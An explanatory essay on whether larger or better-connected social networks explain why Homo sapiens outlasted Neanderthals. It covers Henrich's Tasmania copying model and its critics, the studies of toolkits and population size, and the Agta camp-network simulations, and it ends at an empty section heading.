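# Social Networks, Long-Distance Exchange and Cumulative Culture in the Success of Homo sapiens

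## What the network explanation claims and how it can be tested

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for some 300,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after *Homo sapiens* arrived from Africa. Their fossils range from Portugal to the Altai mountains of central Asia (Villa and Roebroeks 2014, *Neandertal Demise*). They hunted large animals, also ate birds, fish and plants, and made glue from birch bark. They also had children with the newcomers. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues 2024) puts the Neanderthal share of the ancestry of present-day people outside Africa at 2–3%.

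Researchers have attributed the disappearance of other humans to inferior weapons, a narrow diet, simpler language, cold, disease and bad luck. According to the network explanation, *Homo sapiens* lived in larger or better-connected groups, so inventions spread, skills survived when the people who held them died, and neighbours helped each other in bad years.

### Who was in Europe, and when

Archaeologists divide the period by kinds of stone tool and ornament. The names below refer to traditions of making things, and a tradition need not correspond to a people.

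| Tradition or event | Years ago (approximate) | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Palaeolithic | 300,000–40,000 | Neanderthals left most of the European sites |
| First *Homo sapiens* sites in Europe | 50,000–45,000 | Scattered early groups in Bulgaria, Czechia and Germany |
| Aurignacian | 43,000–34,000 | First lasting settlement by *Homo sapiens*; the last Neanderthals disappear early in it |
| Gravettian | 34,000–25,000 | Widespread across Europe |
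| Solutrean | 24,000–19,000 | Southern France and Iberia, in the coldest part of the last ice age |

The last three belong to the Upper Palaeolithic, which runs from about 45,000 to 12,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* made most of the sites from this period. The early arrivals were discovered only recently. Until a few years ago, according to *The ecology, subsistence and diet of ~45,000-year-old Homo sapiens at Ilsenhöhle*, archaeologists tied the first *Homo sapiens* in Europe to the earliest Aurignacian. *Homo sapiens* may also have been in southeastern France 54,000 years ago, but that claim is preliminary.

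Sümer and colleagues estimate that Neanderthals and Homo sapiens overlapped in Europe for at least 5,000 years, but the overlap in any one region was shorter. In *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap*, Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022) used 66 radiocarbon dates from France, northern Spain and Belgium. The earliest or latest known find of a tradition is hardly ever the first or last object its makers left, so they used the spacing between known dates to estimate how much of the record is missing at each end. They estimated an overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years in France and northern Spain. It is not known whether the two populations met there during that time.

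### The terms

Mobile hunter-gatherers live in bands, camp groups of about 25 to 50 people from several families. A band is too small to supply its members with marriage partners for long. It therefore belongs to a maximal band, the several hundred people in neighbouring bands who exchange mates. The archaeologist Wobst used simulations to estimate that Palaeolithic maximal bands had 175 to 300 people in favourable conditions (cited in Romano, Lozano and Fernández-López de Pablo, 2022, *Reconstructing social networks of Late Glacial and Holocene hunter–gatherers*).

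A social network consists of the people or groups between whom goods, mates or information pass, and connectivity is how readily they pass. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* uses one simple measure of connectivity, the share of possible ties that exist. Ten bands have 45 possible ties. If the bands are spread out in a line and each deals only with its neighbours, 9 of those ties exist, and a new kind of spear point has to pass through the eight bands in between to get from one end to the other.

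Cumulative culture is knowledge that people build up over generations by learning from others and adding to it, until it exceeds what one person could invent. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, contrast it with the traditions of chimpanzees, whose tools and tool-use sequences have not exceeded three to five parts. They also report that a male chimpanzee may watch about 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, compared with over 300 for a hunter-gatherer.

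### Four claims in a chain

The network explanation combines four claims: (1) *Homo sapiens* had larger or better-connected networks than Neanderthals; (2) such networks kept and spread more inventions; (3) they also helped groups through local shortages of food or mates; and (4) these benefits were big enough, early enough, to affect who survived. The first and fourth claims must be true for the explanation to hold, but only one of the second and third has to be, because inventions and mutual help are separate ways that networks could have aided survival.

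The claimed difference in networks would be weakened if Neanderthals had contacts as wide as those of *Homo sapiens* of the same date, or if early *Homo sapiens* were just as isolated. There are already cases of both. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, 2026) reports well-connected Neanderthals late in the period. Sümer and colleagues sequenced *Homo sapiens* from about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia and found a single, isolated population with an effective population size of around 300. This is the size of an idealised breeding population with the same genetic diversity, not a head count. In the two best genomes, 5.2% and 7.2% of the DNA lay in long stretches identical on both chromosomes, a sign that the parents shared recent ancestors. The figure for a Neanderthal of similar age from Vindija in Croatia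 is 7.0%.

A defender of the network explanation could reply that the Ranis and Zlatý kůň people left no detectable descendants among later Europeans, as expected if poorly connected populations tend to die out. But this reply makes the explanation apply to connected groups of any kind, not just *Homo sapiens*, so any connected Neanderthal groups should also have lasted.

A network would keep and spread inventions partly because a skill that many people hold survives the death of a few of them, and partly because it brings different inventions together. Migliano and Vinicius point to workshops in Africa 100,000 years ago for processing ochre, a mineral pigment, which combined raw materials from several sources with techniques that had appeared at widely separate times. Evidence against this claim would include small, isolated populations that held on to difficult techniques, or large ones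 that gained nothing from their size. The findings on population size conflict. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* cites laboratory groups that maintained more complex culture when they were larger, one result in the opposite direction, and historical studies with no consistent relationship. The best-known model, in which skills decay when too few people learn them, rests on the disputed case of Tasmania. Neanderthal glue also poses a difficulty for the claim. Making pitch from bark means heating it to between 340 and 400°C without air, and Villa and Roebroeks cite examples from about 200,000 and 80,000 years ago. Either thinly spread people kept up a demanding technique for a very long time or they invented it more than once.

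The claim that networks helped people through bad years has more support from living foragers than any other part of the explanation. In remarks published by ScienceAlert, the anthropologist Ariane Burke called networks a "safety net" through which groups learn where the animals are, form partnerships and gain temporary access to other people's land in a crisis. Partners can help only if they are having a better year. Evidence that exchange partners lived close together in similar environments, or that the worst years struck whole regions at once, would therefore count against the claim.

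The survival of *Homo sapiens* rather than Neanderthals can also be explained without giving either population an advantage. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, modelled two populations of equal ability. Chance decides which of them gains or loses ground, but *Homo sapiens* keep arriving from Africa while no new Neanderthals arrive, so the Neanderthals eventually disappear. The model cannot be rejected for a wide range of parameter values. To improve on it, the network explanation has to predict something that chance and migration do not, such as Neanderthals surviving longest where their own social ties were strongest. The causes may also have varied by region. Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, mapped suitable habitat for both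 populations and concluded that the mix of causes differed between western and southeastern Europe.

### Band size, population, connectivity and intelligence

Arguments about Neanderthals often confuse these four, although each can vary independently. A thousand people can live in forty bands of 25 or twenty of 50. People in the forty bands may marry only into neighboring bands or across a whole region. We can't infer from band size or marriage range how fast any one person learns to strike a blade from a core.

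An early statement of the explanation shows how easily its separate claims merge. Mellars (1996), in *The Emergence of Biologically Modern Populations in Europe*, argued that population rose sharply when *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe. He argued that denser population led to larger residential groups, more specialised roles within them, firmer territories, and alliances over several hundred kilometres, all supported by more complex language. His evidence for the rise in population was the number of occupied sites and the DNA of living Europeans. More sites may well mean more people, but they do not by themselves show that the camps were bigger or that people in one camp knew those in the next. Mellars did treat innate intelligence as "an entirely separate question" that archaeology is badly placed to answer.

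Population size and social connection are different things, but even a writer who wants to separate them can conflate them. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* attributes the Upper Palaeolithic flowering to how many people there were and how they were connected, rather than to what was in their heads. The people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň illustrate the difference. A woman from Zlatý kůň was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of the people at Ranis. Their population, with only a few hundred breeding members, therefore kept family ties between what are now Czechia and Germany, while apparently having none with other *Homo sapiens*.

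Researchers distinguish these causes when asked about them one at a time. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, had 216 respondents rate possible contributing factors in the Neanderthals' disappearance on a scale from 0 to 6. Population size averaged 4.44, social advantages of *Homo sapiens* 3.19 and cognitive advantages 2.19. Respondents disagreed noticeably more about social advantages than about population size. The survey measures belief, and "social advantages" covers more than networks.

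The four may still affect one another, even when considered separately. If *Homo sapiens* had better language, for example, it would presumably have made distant ties easier to maintain. In *Palaeolithic Social Networks and Behavioural Modernity*, Gravel-Miguel and Coward cite work suggesting that density, mobility and connectivity may matter more than cognition for maintaining complex traditions, but they warn against assuming that other human species formed ties as we do.

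### What the evidence can and cannot record

Five kinds of evidence bear on networks, and each has a characteristic weakness.

- **Stone.** Geologists can often identify where a piece of flint or obsidian came from, which gives its transfer distance, the distance from the source to the place where someone discarded it; but one traveller and a string of neighbours passing it along (down-the-line exchange) produce the same distance.
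- **Ornaments.** Living foragers often exchange beads and similar objects to cement alliances, but Palaeolithic samples are small, and early excavators probably overlooked some of what was there.
- **Style.** Similar objects can reflect contact, common descent or a common task, and they may not even identify the species: Mogensen (2026), in *Did our human ancestors and Neanderthals share a common culture?*, reports a study of Üçağızlı II cave in Türkiye which argues that some Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* shared cultural practices.
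- **Genomes.** DNA is a record of who had children with whom, and gifts, visits and lessons leave no trace in it.
- **Models.** A simulation can establish that a process would be enough to produce an outcome, given its assumptions, and leaves open whether the process took place.

Groups can share a style of tools and art but differ in ancestry. Gelabert, Sawyer and colleagues (2026), in *Early Gravettian genomic data from Western Europe reveal population movements*, describe Gravettian tools, art and burials that suggest contact across the continent among people from at least two distinct ancestry groups. Ideas may have spread over longer distances than people moved to marry. The sample may also be missing intermediate populations, since it includes genome-wide data from fewer than 50 people for the Gravettian, the Solutrean and a third tradition combined.

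Gravel-Miguel and Coward consider it realistic to date Palaeolithic sites only to within slices of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 years, so two sites that look like neighbours on a map may be many generations apart. They also built a simulation in which the true network was known. It had ten camps of twelve people, half of them travellers and half makers of objects, who could pick up the style of the camps they visited. Gravel-Miguel and Coward then tried to infer the visits from the similarity of discarded objects, in one version with few discards and in another with many. They concluded that archaeologists should be cautious about such reconstructions, especially for societies that made and threw away little, as most Palaeolithic ones did.

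### Neanderthals at 50,000 years ago and Homo sapiens at 25,000

If culture accumulates, later people should have more of it whatever their species, so a fair comparison of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* needs sites of similar age. Popular comparisons often set a Neanderthal cave from about 50,000 years ago beside a *Homo sapiens* camp from about 25,000 years ago. The camp will usually look richer and better supplied, but that may be because it is 25,000 years younger. For this reason, Villa and Roebroeks restricted their review to the period between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago and compared Neanderthals with *Homo sapiens* living at the same time in Africa and southwest Asia.

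The difference in the pace of change depends heavily on which traditions are compared. Mellars contrasted some 200,000 years of near-stagnation among the Neanderthals with Upper Palaeolithic toolkits that changed every 3,000 to 5,000 years or less. Villa and Roebroeks compared several late Neanderthal traditions, each lasting about 30,000 years, with a South African *Homo sapiens* tradition that lasted about 20,000, which leaves only a modest gap. Mellars's evidence for larger settlements has a similar problem, since by his own account it is clearest in the middle and later Upper Palaeolithic, when there were no Neanderthals left to compete with.

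The climate also changed. Europe swung between cold and milder phases 50,000 years ago, but by 25,000 years ago it was in the Last Glacial Maximum. *A 23,000-year-old southern Iberian individual links human groups* reports that population then contracted dramatically and people in central Europe retreated south. Such cold could break up networks or extend them. Romano and colleagues describe a model by Fitzhugh and others in which bands are most connected where food is scarce and unpredictable and contact takes little effort to maintain. The long-distance movement of shells 25,000 years ago might then be a response to hardship that was less necessary for Neanderthals in milder phases.

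Better comparisons exist, but each has problems. Comparing the two groups within Europe between about 45,000 and 40,000 years ago keeps place, date and climate roughly constant, but there are few sites, and archaeologists still argue over who made some of the tools. The Châtelperronian, a French and Spanish tradition of that time with ornaments and bone tools, is usually credited to Neanderthals because of their remains at two sites, but the link between the remains and the artefacts is contested. Africa has *Homo sapiens* sites of the right age, but in very different environments. Villa and Roebroeks found no significant difference between the African and Neanderthal records in how far stone travelled. This removes one argument for larger *Homo sapiens* networks, but it does not show that the networks were equal, because one group could have obtained distant stone through exchange and the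 other by walking long distances.

Comparing *Homo sapiens* sites from different periods provides another test. If Aurignacian and Gravettian sites differ in transported goods or shared style as much as Gravettian sites differ from Neanderthal ones, then date and climate alone can produce a contrast of that size.

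## Tasmania and the model that ties skill to population size

About 34,000 years ago, people walked from mainland Australia to Tasmania across what is now the floor of the Bass Strait. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the sea rose and left their descendants on an island four-fifths the size of Ireland, 200 km from the mainland. They apparently had no contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the Tasmanian toolkit shrank during those ten millennia because too few people remained to copy from. Archaeologists have since applied his mathematical model and similar ones to much of the Palaeolithic.

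### What the Tasmanians lost

Europeans recorded about 24 items in the Tasmanian toolkit. Tasmanian men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. People across the strait had nearly all the Tasmanian tools and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and ground-edge axes. Mainlanders may have acquired some of these things after the sea rose, so the gap alone does not show that Tasmanians lost them. Henrich himself wrote that the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" them.

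Bone tools are the clearest loss. Tasmanians were making them at least 18,000 years ago. Rocky Cape had 3 stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and by about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had disappeared. Tasmanians may have lost warm clothing along with them. Wear marks suggest that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore only loose wallaby skins and grease, while their neighbours in southern Australia wore possum-skin cloaks.

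The evidence that Tasmanians lost fishing is weaker. The archaeologist Jones estimated from bones at sites 8,000 to 5,000 years old that fish made up about 21% of the meat in the diet. Fish bones had disappeared across the island by 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Another archaeologist, Bassett, thinks the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue up to European contact while fish bones do not, though he accepts that the Tasmanians may never have developed fishing.

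Some archaeologists argue that the Tasmanians gave up technologies that were no longer worth the effort. They could do without fish because they had seals and seabirds to eat, and grease may have kept out the cold better than clothes. Henrich tested this idea by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is at least as harsh and the food was similar. The people there fished with lines, spears and nets, wore sewn capes and sealskin moccasins, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. Climate alone is therefore a poor explanation, but the two places differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

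Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept the loss of only one technology, bone points. Henrich's explanation works only if the abandoned skills were harder to learn than the ones that survived. But making a bone point only required breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. The islanders went on weaving baskets, mining ochre and making shell necklaces, all of which look harder. Vaesen and colleagues also count seaworthy bark canoes among the difficult things that Tasmanians still made, whereas Henrich describes crude canoe-rafts that women pulled along by swimming beside them. Neither side measured how hard a bone point or a canoe is to copy, so this part of the dispute rests on judgement.

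### How the model works

Henrich gives each person a number, *z*, for their level of skill at something such as making nets. Henrich (2006) later explained that "skill" included knowledge. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of these.

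In the model, learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The most common result is below the expert's by α, the transmission loss, and β measures how widely the results spread. The long tail raises the average to 0.577β above the most common result, so the average learner finishes α − 0.577β below the expert.

The expert, though, started out above everyone else. In a population of *N* people whose skills follow the same kind of curve, the best person stands on average β ln *N* above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the population raises the expert's lead by the same amount, 0.69β. Subtracting the learners' shortfall from the expert's lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

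Δz̄ = β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, at a population of

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a skill whose α is seven times β, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 people. Two groups of 400 that never meet each lose skill at a rate of 0.43β per generation. If the groups join, so that everyone can learn from the best of all 800, skill rises by 0.26β per generation, even though the total number of people and their ability to learn are unchanged.

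The threshold climbs steeply with difficulty:

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A fall in population therefore removes hard skills and spares easy ones. Henrich illustrates this with a drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000. A hard skill, with α/β at 8, goes from improving by 0.87β per generation to declining by 0.52β. An easier skill, with α/β at 5, keeps improving, but more slowly. Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer while bone tools were disappearing, which fits the mixed pattern the model predicts.

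*N* counts only the people who could learn a given skill, so it is smaller than the number of inhabitants. Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He left out children, allowed for men and women learning different skills, removed a fifth of the remainder as too old to learn new practices, and arrived at 800. According to the formula, 800 learners can sustain skills with α/β up to about 7.3. The same reduction leaves 60 learners in a maximal band of 300 people, too few even for the top row of the table. If the model is right, Palaeolithic people who kept up difficult techniques must have learned from people well beyond their maximal band. That would include the Neanderthals who made birch pitch, unless pitch is easier to copy than it seems.

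Henrich also wanted to explain why the lost skills never came back. If a technique had disappeared by chance, say because its few experts died young, somebody should have reinvented it in the following four thousand years. In his model, people can reinvent a technique repeatedly, but each time the copies deteriorate until the technique is lost again.

With α and β fixed, skill rises or falls forever, so the equation does not predict where or when a decline will end. Henrich explains why the Tasmanians settled at a simpler toolkit by supposing that they switched to things that were easier to copy. The decline was also very slow. At least 6,500 years, or more than 200 generations, passed between the flooding of the land bridge and the last bone tools. If copying losses were the cause, bone tools were probably only slightly too hard for a population of that size to keep making.

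### Many groups instead of one

Hunter-gatherers live in separate groups, so not everyone can watch the best toolmaker. In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) therefore simulated a population divided into groups, usually 100, with migration between them. Learners first copied a parent and could then improve by copying another adult, and more skilled adults attracted more learners. Each simulation ran for 100 generations.

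Beyond about 50 groups, adding more made little difference, and skill depended mainly on how much the groups interacted. In one simulation, Powell and colleagues made half of the map ten times as densely settled as the other half. Skill remained higher in the dense half throughout, even though people could move between the halves. In another, density was the same everywhere but people in one half ranged ten times as far, and skill was higher there. Migration between groups thus had the same effect as a larger population, so a scattered population could in principle make up for its low numbers by travelling. Migration helped most with the hardest skills.

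Powell and colleagues used the model to explain the timing of "modern behaviour", archaeologists' term for a set of traits that includes art, ornaments, fine blades and worked bone. It became common in Europe about 45,000 years ago. Estimates from living people's mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother, give Europe an effective population size of 2,905 at that time, or one person per 3,000 square kilometres. Powell and colleagues took this density as the minimum for modern behaviour and calculated when other regions reached it.

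| Region | Reached Europe's density (years ago) | Modern behaviour in the archaeological record (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101,000 | 90,000–70,000, then again from about 40,000 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40,000 | Roughly the same date |
| Southern Asia | 52,000 | 30,000 |
| Northern and central Asia | 40,000 | 22,000 |

Powell and colleagues concluded that demography could explain, without any late change in the brain, why modern behaviour appeared at different times in different places and some 100,000 years after modern anatomy. But their model fits the evidence only loosely. Europe supplies the minimum density, so it can't test the model, and the predicted dates for two of the other four regions are about 20,000 years too early. To account for this, they suggest that the Asian samples mixed several distinct populations, which inflates the estimates, or that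 groups in southern Asia had too little contact. Their population estimates also don't explain why ornaments and bone points became scarce in Africa after 70,000 years ago, because the DNA shows no fall in population then. The European estimate ranges from 280 to 15,934, so the minimum density is itself very uncertain.

Another difficulty with using living people's DNA is that it describes their ancestors wherever those ancestors lived. The early population of Ranis and Zlatý kůň left no detectable descendants, so it would not show up. Vaesen and colleagues point to another set of genetic estimates, based on many parts of the genome, in which Europe's population was at a historic low when the Upper Palaeolithic began and Africa's was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), which Powell, Shennan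 and Thomas also signed, that all such methods confound how many people there were with how divided they were. They are right, but this problem also weakens the 2009 estimates, even for the regions where Powell and colleagues had evidence that people mixed.

Even researchers who accept that small populations lose technology doubt that population size explains the whole period. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, reason that more people should produce more inventions, which should support more people. Yet large-brained humans lived in Africa and western Eurasia for perhaps 150,000 years while innovating slowly at best. They suggest that rapid climate swings and overhunting contributed to the eventual change.

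None of this work estimates *N* for Neanderthals. Henrich suggested only that group size and sociability, rather than genes for cognition, might explain why Neanderthal technology differed from ours.

### Who learns from whom

The formula assumes that learners can identify an expert and copy that person. Vaesen and colleagues report simulations of other ways of learning. If learners copy whatever is most common, or only their own parent, population size has no effect on skill. If they copy people at random, population size affects skill only within a certain range. Several studies of small-scale societies have found that people learn mainly from their parents, so Vaesen and colleagues see no grounds for assuming that any ancient population sought out its best practitioners.

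They also object to the idea that people who lose some skill will switch to a simpler tool. A community that nets 100 fish a day might net only 90 after an epidemic kills some of its members. The survivors might take up hand lines, but they might also keep the nets and accept a smaller catch, since they have fewer people to feed. They could also trade for food or spend more time practising.

Henrich's original paper allowed for learning from parents. If a share *p* of learners copy the expert and the rest copy a parent, the change in skill is *p* times what it would be if everyone copied the expert. Progress and decline both slow down, but the population threshold between them stays the same, and population size stops mattering only if nobody copies an expert. Multiplying the whole formula by *p* relies on the generous assumption that children who copy a parent lose no skill on average. If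 they lose as much as other learners, population size still matters, but the threshold is higher.

Henrich and colleagues argue that the field studies support the view that people learn in two stages, from their parents in childhood and from others later. When asked whom they learned from, people tend to name a parent. But Aunger compared the food taboos that parents and their grown children in the Congo Basin actually observed, and found that people had revised theirs after about age 20 under the influence of non-relatives. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, also say they learned most skills from their parents, yet young men learn from great elephant hunters. The Aka have also recently adopted the crossbow, which their parents can't have passed down.

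This is good evidence that foragers learn outside the family. Whether they choose the most skilled person available is less clear, and Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that some of the studies don't show whether people chose teachers for their skill, prestige or age. The best measurements they cite come from Bell's study of women in Tonga learning a new weaving technique. The weavers' skills fitted the Gumbel curve, and his estimates of α and β made a loss of skill plausible if instructors were not good enough. These results may not apply to Ice Age foragers, but few other studies have estimated α and β.

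The reply also lists models that reach a similar result in other ways. In one, small populations lose more of their separate techniques even when children copy only their parents, much as small populations lose genetic variants by chance. *Greater than the sum of its parts* describes a model in which the number of tools rises with the square of the population, or with its fourth power when people invent by combining existing tools. Doubling the population would then multiply the number of tools by 4 or by 16. But this model assumes, based on earlier models, that larger populations lose fewer tools, so it doesn't independently support that claim. Experiments with laboratory groups have given mixed results. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes improved when learners had one earlier maker to copy, or none, but not when they had two or four.

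Henrich and colleagues say very little about Tasmania itself. They leave the case for a separate paper and add that "little hinges on this single example". In a footnote, they say that critics should consider the bone tools together with everything the Tasmanians did with them, so the loss would be more serious if the tools were used to sew winter clothes.

### Toolkits of recent peoples

If the model is right, larger populations should have more tools, and more complicated ones. Most tests use the anthropologist Oswalt's method of counting the tools a people used to get food and the distinct parts in each. Among 23 foraging peoples, the Tasmanians tied for last with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. Henrich took the tie as support for his model. However, the Tiwi live in the tropics, where foragers have simpler toolkits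 on average than in temperate places, so isolation may not explain their simple toolkit.

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfishing gear of ten island peoples around the time of early European contact. The larger populations had more kinds of tool, with more parts per tool. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern among 40 farming and herding peoples on several continents. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. Rainfall and temperature did not explain the relationship.

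By contrast, an earlier study led by Collard of 20 hunter-gatherer peoples around the world found no effect of population size. Toolkits varied instead with temperature and plant productivity, which the study used as measures of how likely food was to run short. *Tool use as adaptation* summarises another study by Collard's team, of North American hunter-gatherers in the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, which also supported the risk of food shortage as the explanation. The proposed reason is that people invest in specialised equipment where a failed hunt could be fatal. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only the Oceanian study and the one on farmers and herders supported population size. They doubt even those two, because larger societies have more specialists, who get better at a craft by practising it full-time.

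Other critics go further. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, Read (2012) rejected the relationship between population size and artifact complexity for Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) maintains that all the data on hunter-gatherer toolkits favour the risk explanation and that the copying model works only with implausibly high levels of skill.

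Henrich and colleagues reply that the studies of foragers measured the wrong thing, because *N* is the number of people who learn from one another and a census of one community does not show that. One of the datasets treats nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. Henrich and colleagues compare this way of testing the model to counting the kinds of tools in American cities and finding no more in large cities than in small ones. The head counts are also unreliable. For 15 Californian peoples, the source behind most of the negative results agrees with a more careful survey on only one, and for the Yokuts of the northern foothills it gives 360 people where the survey gives 3,900. Several of the negative studies also reuse much of the same data, so they are not six independent failures.

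Collard and colleagues had already answered part of this. Their figures for farmers and herders were also ethnographers' raw estimates, not adjusted for contact between groups, yet they showed the effect. Henrich and colleagues respond that the farming peoples were larger and more distinct from their neighbours, so a head count came closer to the true *N*. That is plausible, but it makes the model very hard to test on foragers, who are rarely cut off from their neighbours. People on remote islands are the exception, so Tasmania matters rather more than Henrich and colleagues allow.

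Collard and colleagues offer three possible reasons why farmers and foragers differ. Food production may change what limits a toolkit. Foragers may share information more freely, which would offset their small numbers. Or population size may start to matter only above about 12,000 people, the size of the largest foraging group in their data. In 2023, *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* still described the link between population and toolkits as "highly debated" and possibly stronger among food producers. Everyone in Palaeolithic Europe was a hunter-gatherer, so if population size matters only among farmers, or only above about 12,000 people, a larger population would have had little effect on the toolkits of *Homo sapiens* there. If foragers instead make up for small numbers by sharing information, the relevant evidence would be signs of contact between their camps.

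## Agta and BaYaka camps and the effect of network shape on invention

Anthropologists can record visits between the camps of living foragers, though not between Palaeolithic ones. Migliano, Battiston and colleagues (2020), in *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution*, recorded visits among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, and then simulated inventions arising and spreading through the recorded networks. The most advanced invention appeared sooner on the patchy Agta networks than in a population where everyone was in touch with everyone else. This is unexpected under the copying models of skill and population size, in which more contact has a similar effect to more people.

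### A month of contacts

Adults in two Agta communities wore small radio sensors on wristbands or belts for four weeks. One community had 53 adults in seven forest camps spread over 36 square kilometres, and the other had 37 adults in three camps along 5 km of coast. Each sensor sent a signal every hour, and any other sensor within 3 metres stored it. Migliano and colleagues excluded data from between 8 pm and 5 am because they would mostly have shown who slept in the same shelter.

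In the forest, 59% of possible pairs within camps came that close at least once, compared with 28% of pairs from different camps. On the coast, the figures were 85% and 56%. Close relatives made up a smaller share of contacts between camps than within them, so people who were not close kin did much to connect the wider network. Such networks depend on frequent movement, and Migliano and Vinicius report that hunter-gatherer families move every 16 days on average.

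Sensors record who was near whom, but not what they said or taught. Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, caution that nobody yet knows how closely proximity networks match the way knowledge spreads.

### The search for a medicine

Everyone in the simulation begins with the same six medicinal plants, two worth 10 points, two worth 8 and two worth 6. People take turns to pick a partner, usually someone they were often recorded with, and the pair mix three of their plants or medicines. Of the 20 possible first mixtures, one produces a better medicine called A1 and another produces B1. A1 is an ingredient of A2, which is an ingredient of A3, and the B medicines form a similar series. The final medicine requires A3, B3 and either A2 or B2, so someone has to combine the two series. When a pair discover a medicine, all their contacts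 learn it immediately. A round ends when everyone has had a turn.

Migliano and colleagues ran this simulation 1,000 times on each community's network and 1,000 times on a fully connected network of the same size, in which every discovery reaches everyone. They also ran a version on the real networks in which discoverers told only their parents, children, siblings and spouses.

| Average rounds until the final medicine | Forest camps | Coastal camps |
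|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 509.5 | 698.7 |
| Agta network, all contacts told | 177.3 | 516.7 |
| Agta network, only close kin told | 60.7 | 99.0 |

When all contacts were told of a discovery, the final medicine appeared 2.9 times as fast in the forest and 1.4 times as fast on the coast as in the fully connected network. When only close kin were told, it appeared 8.4 times as fast in the forest and 7.1 times as fast on the coast. Chance strongly affected individual runs. For example, the forest average of 177.3 rounds has a standard deviation of 250.5.

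Full connection slows the search because people choose ingredients in proportion to their value. A1 is worth 48 points, as much as the six original plants put together, so anyone who knows it picks it about half the time. A2 is worth 109 and A3 188. Once a person knows all three, the original plants account for only 12% of picks, yet B1 can be made only by mixing three of those plants. A population that hears about every discovery at once therefore tends to advance quickly through one series and never start the other.

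In a partially connected network, subgroups are separate enough to develop different ideas but linked enough to share them. One family can work on the A medicines while another works on the B medicines, and a meeting between them can then produce the final medicine. In the forest, pairs from different camps made 31% of the discoveries at the first step and 48% at the last. On the coast, their share rose only from 36% to 39%, but the share made by people who were not kin rose from 31% to 48%.

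### What the BaYaka add

The rule about telling only close kin comes from the BaYaka, foragers in the rainforests of Congo. In one BaYaka population, people collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knew them all. They passed on this knowledge mainly to spouses and relatives. In the simulations, too, nobody ended up knowing every medicine.

The fastest results therefore combine Agta contacts with BaYaka habits of sharing, and no one has shown that the Agta guard their medicines in the same way. People may also be less secretive about other kinds of knowledge. According to Derex and Mesoudi, the foragers in the plant study shared plants with other uses much more widely. If people share knowledge of spears and nets that freely, the middle row of the table fits better, and the coastal camps gained only modestly from the shape of their network. None of the three versions had everyone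 mixing freely but telling only their kin, so it is hard to tell how much of the largest gain came from the camp network and how much from the secrecy.

Results for single camps suggest that secrecy sped up invention considerably. When people told all their contacts, the real network was not significantly faster than full connection in four of six individual camps. When they told only close kin, the time fell by at least about half in all six. Having several camps reduced the time further. The 37 adults of the coastal group needed 99 rounds, while a single camp of 36 needed 169.

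The simulation also makes it easy for camps to stay different from one another, because discoverers tell their contacts but those contacts don't tell anyone else. In a real community where more than half of the people from different camps meet within a month, people who heard about a good remedy would presumably tell others.

### Group size in the laboratory

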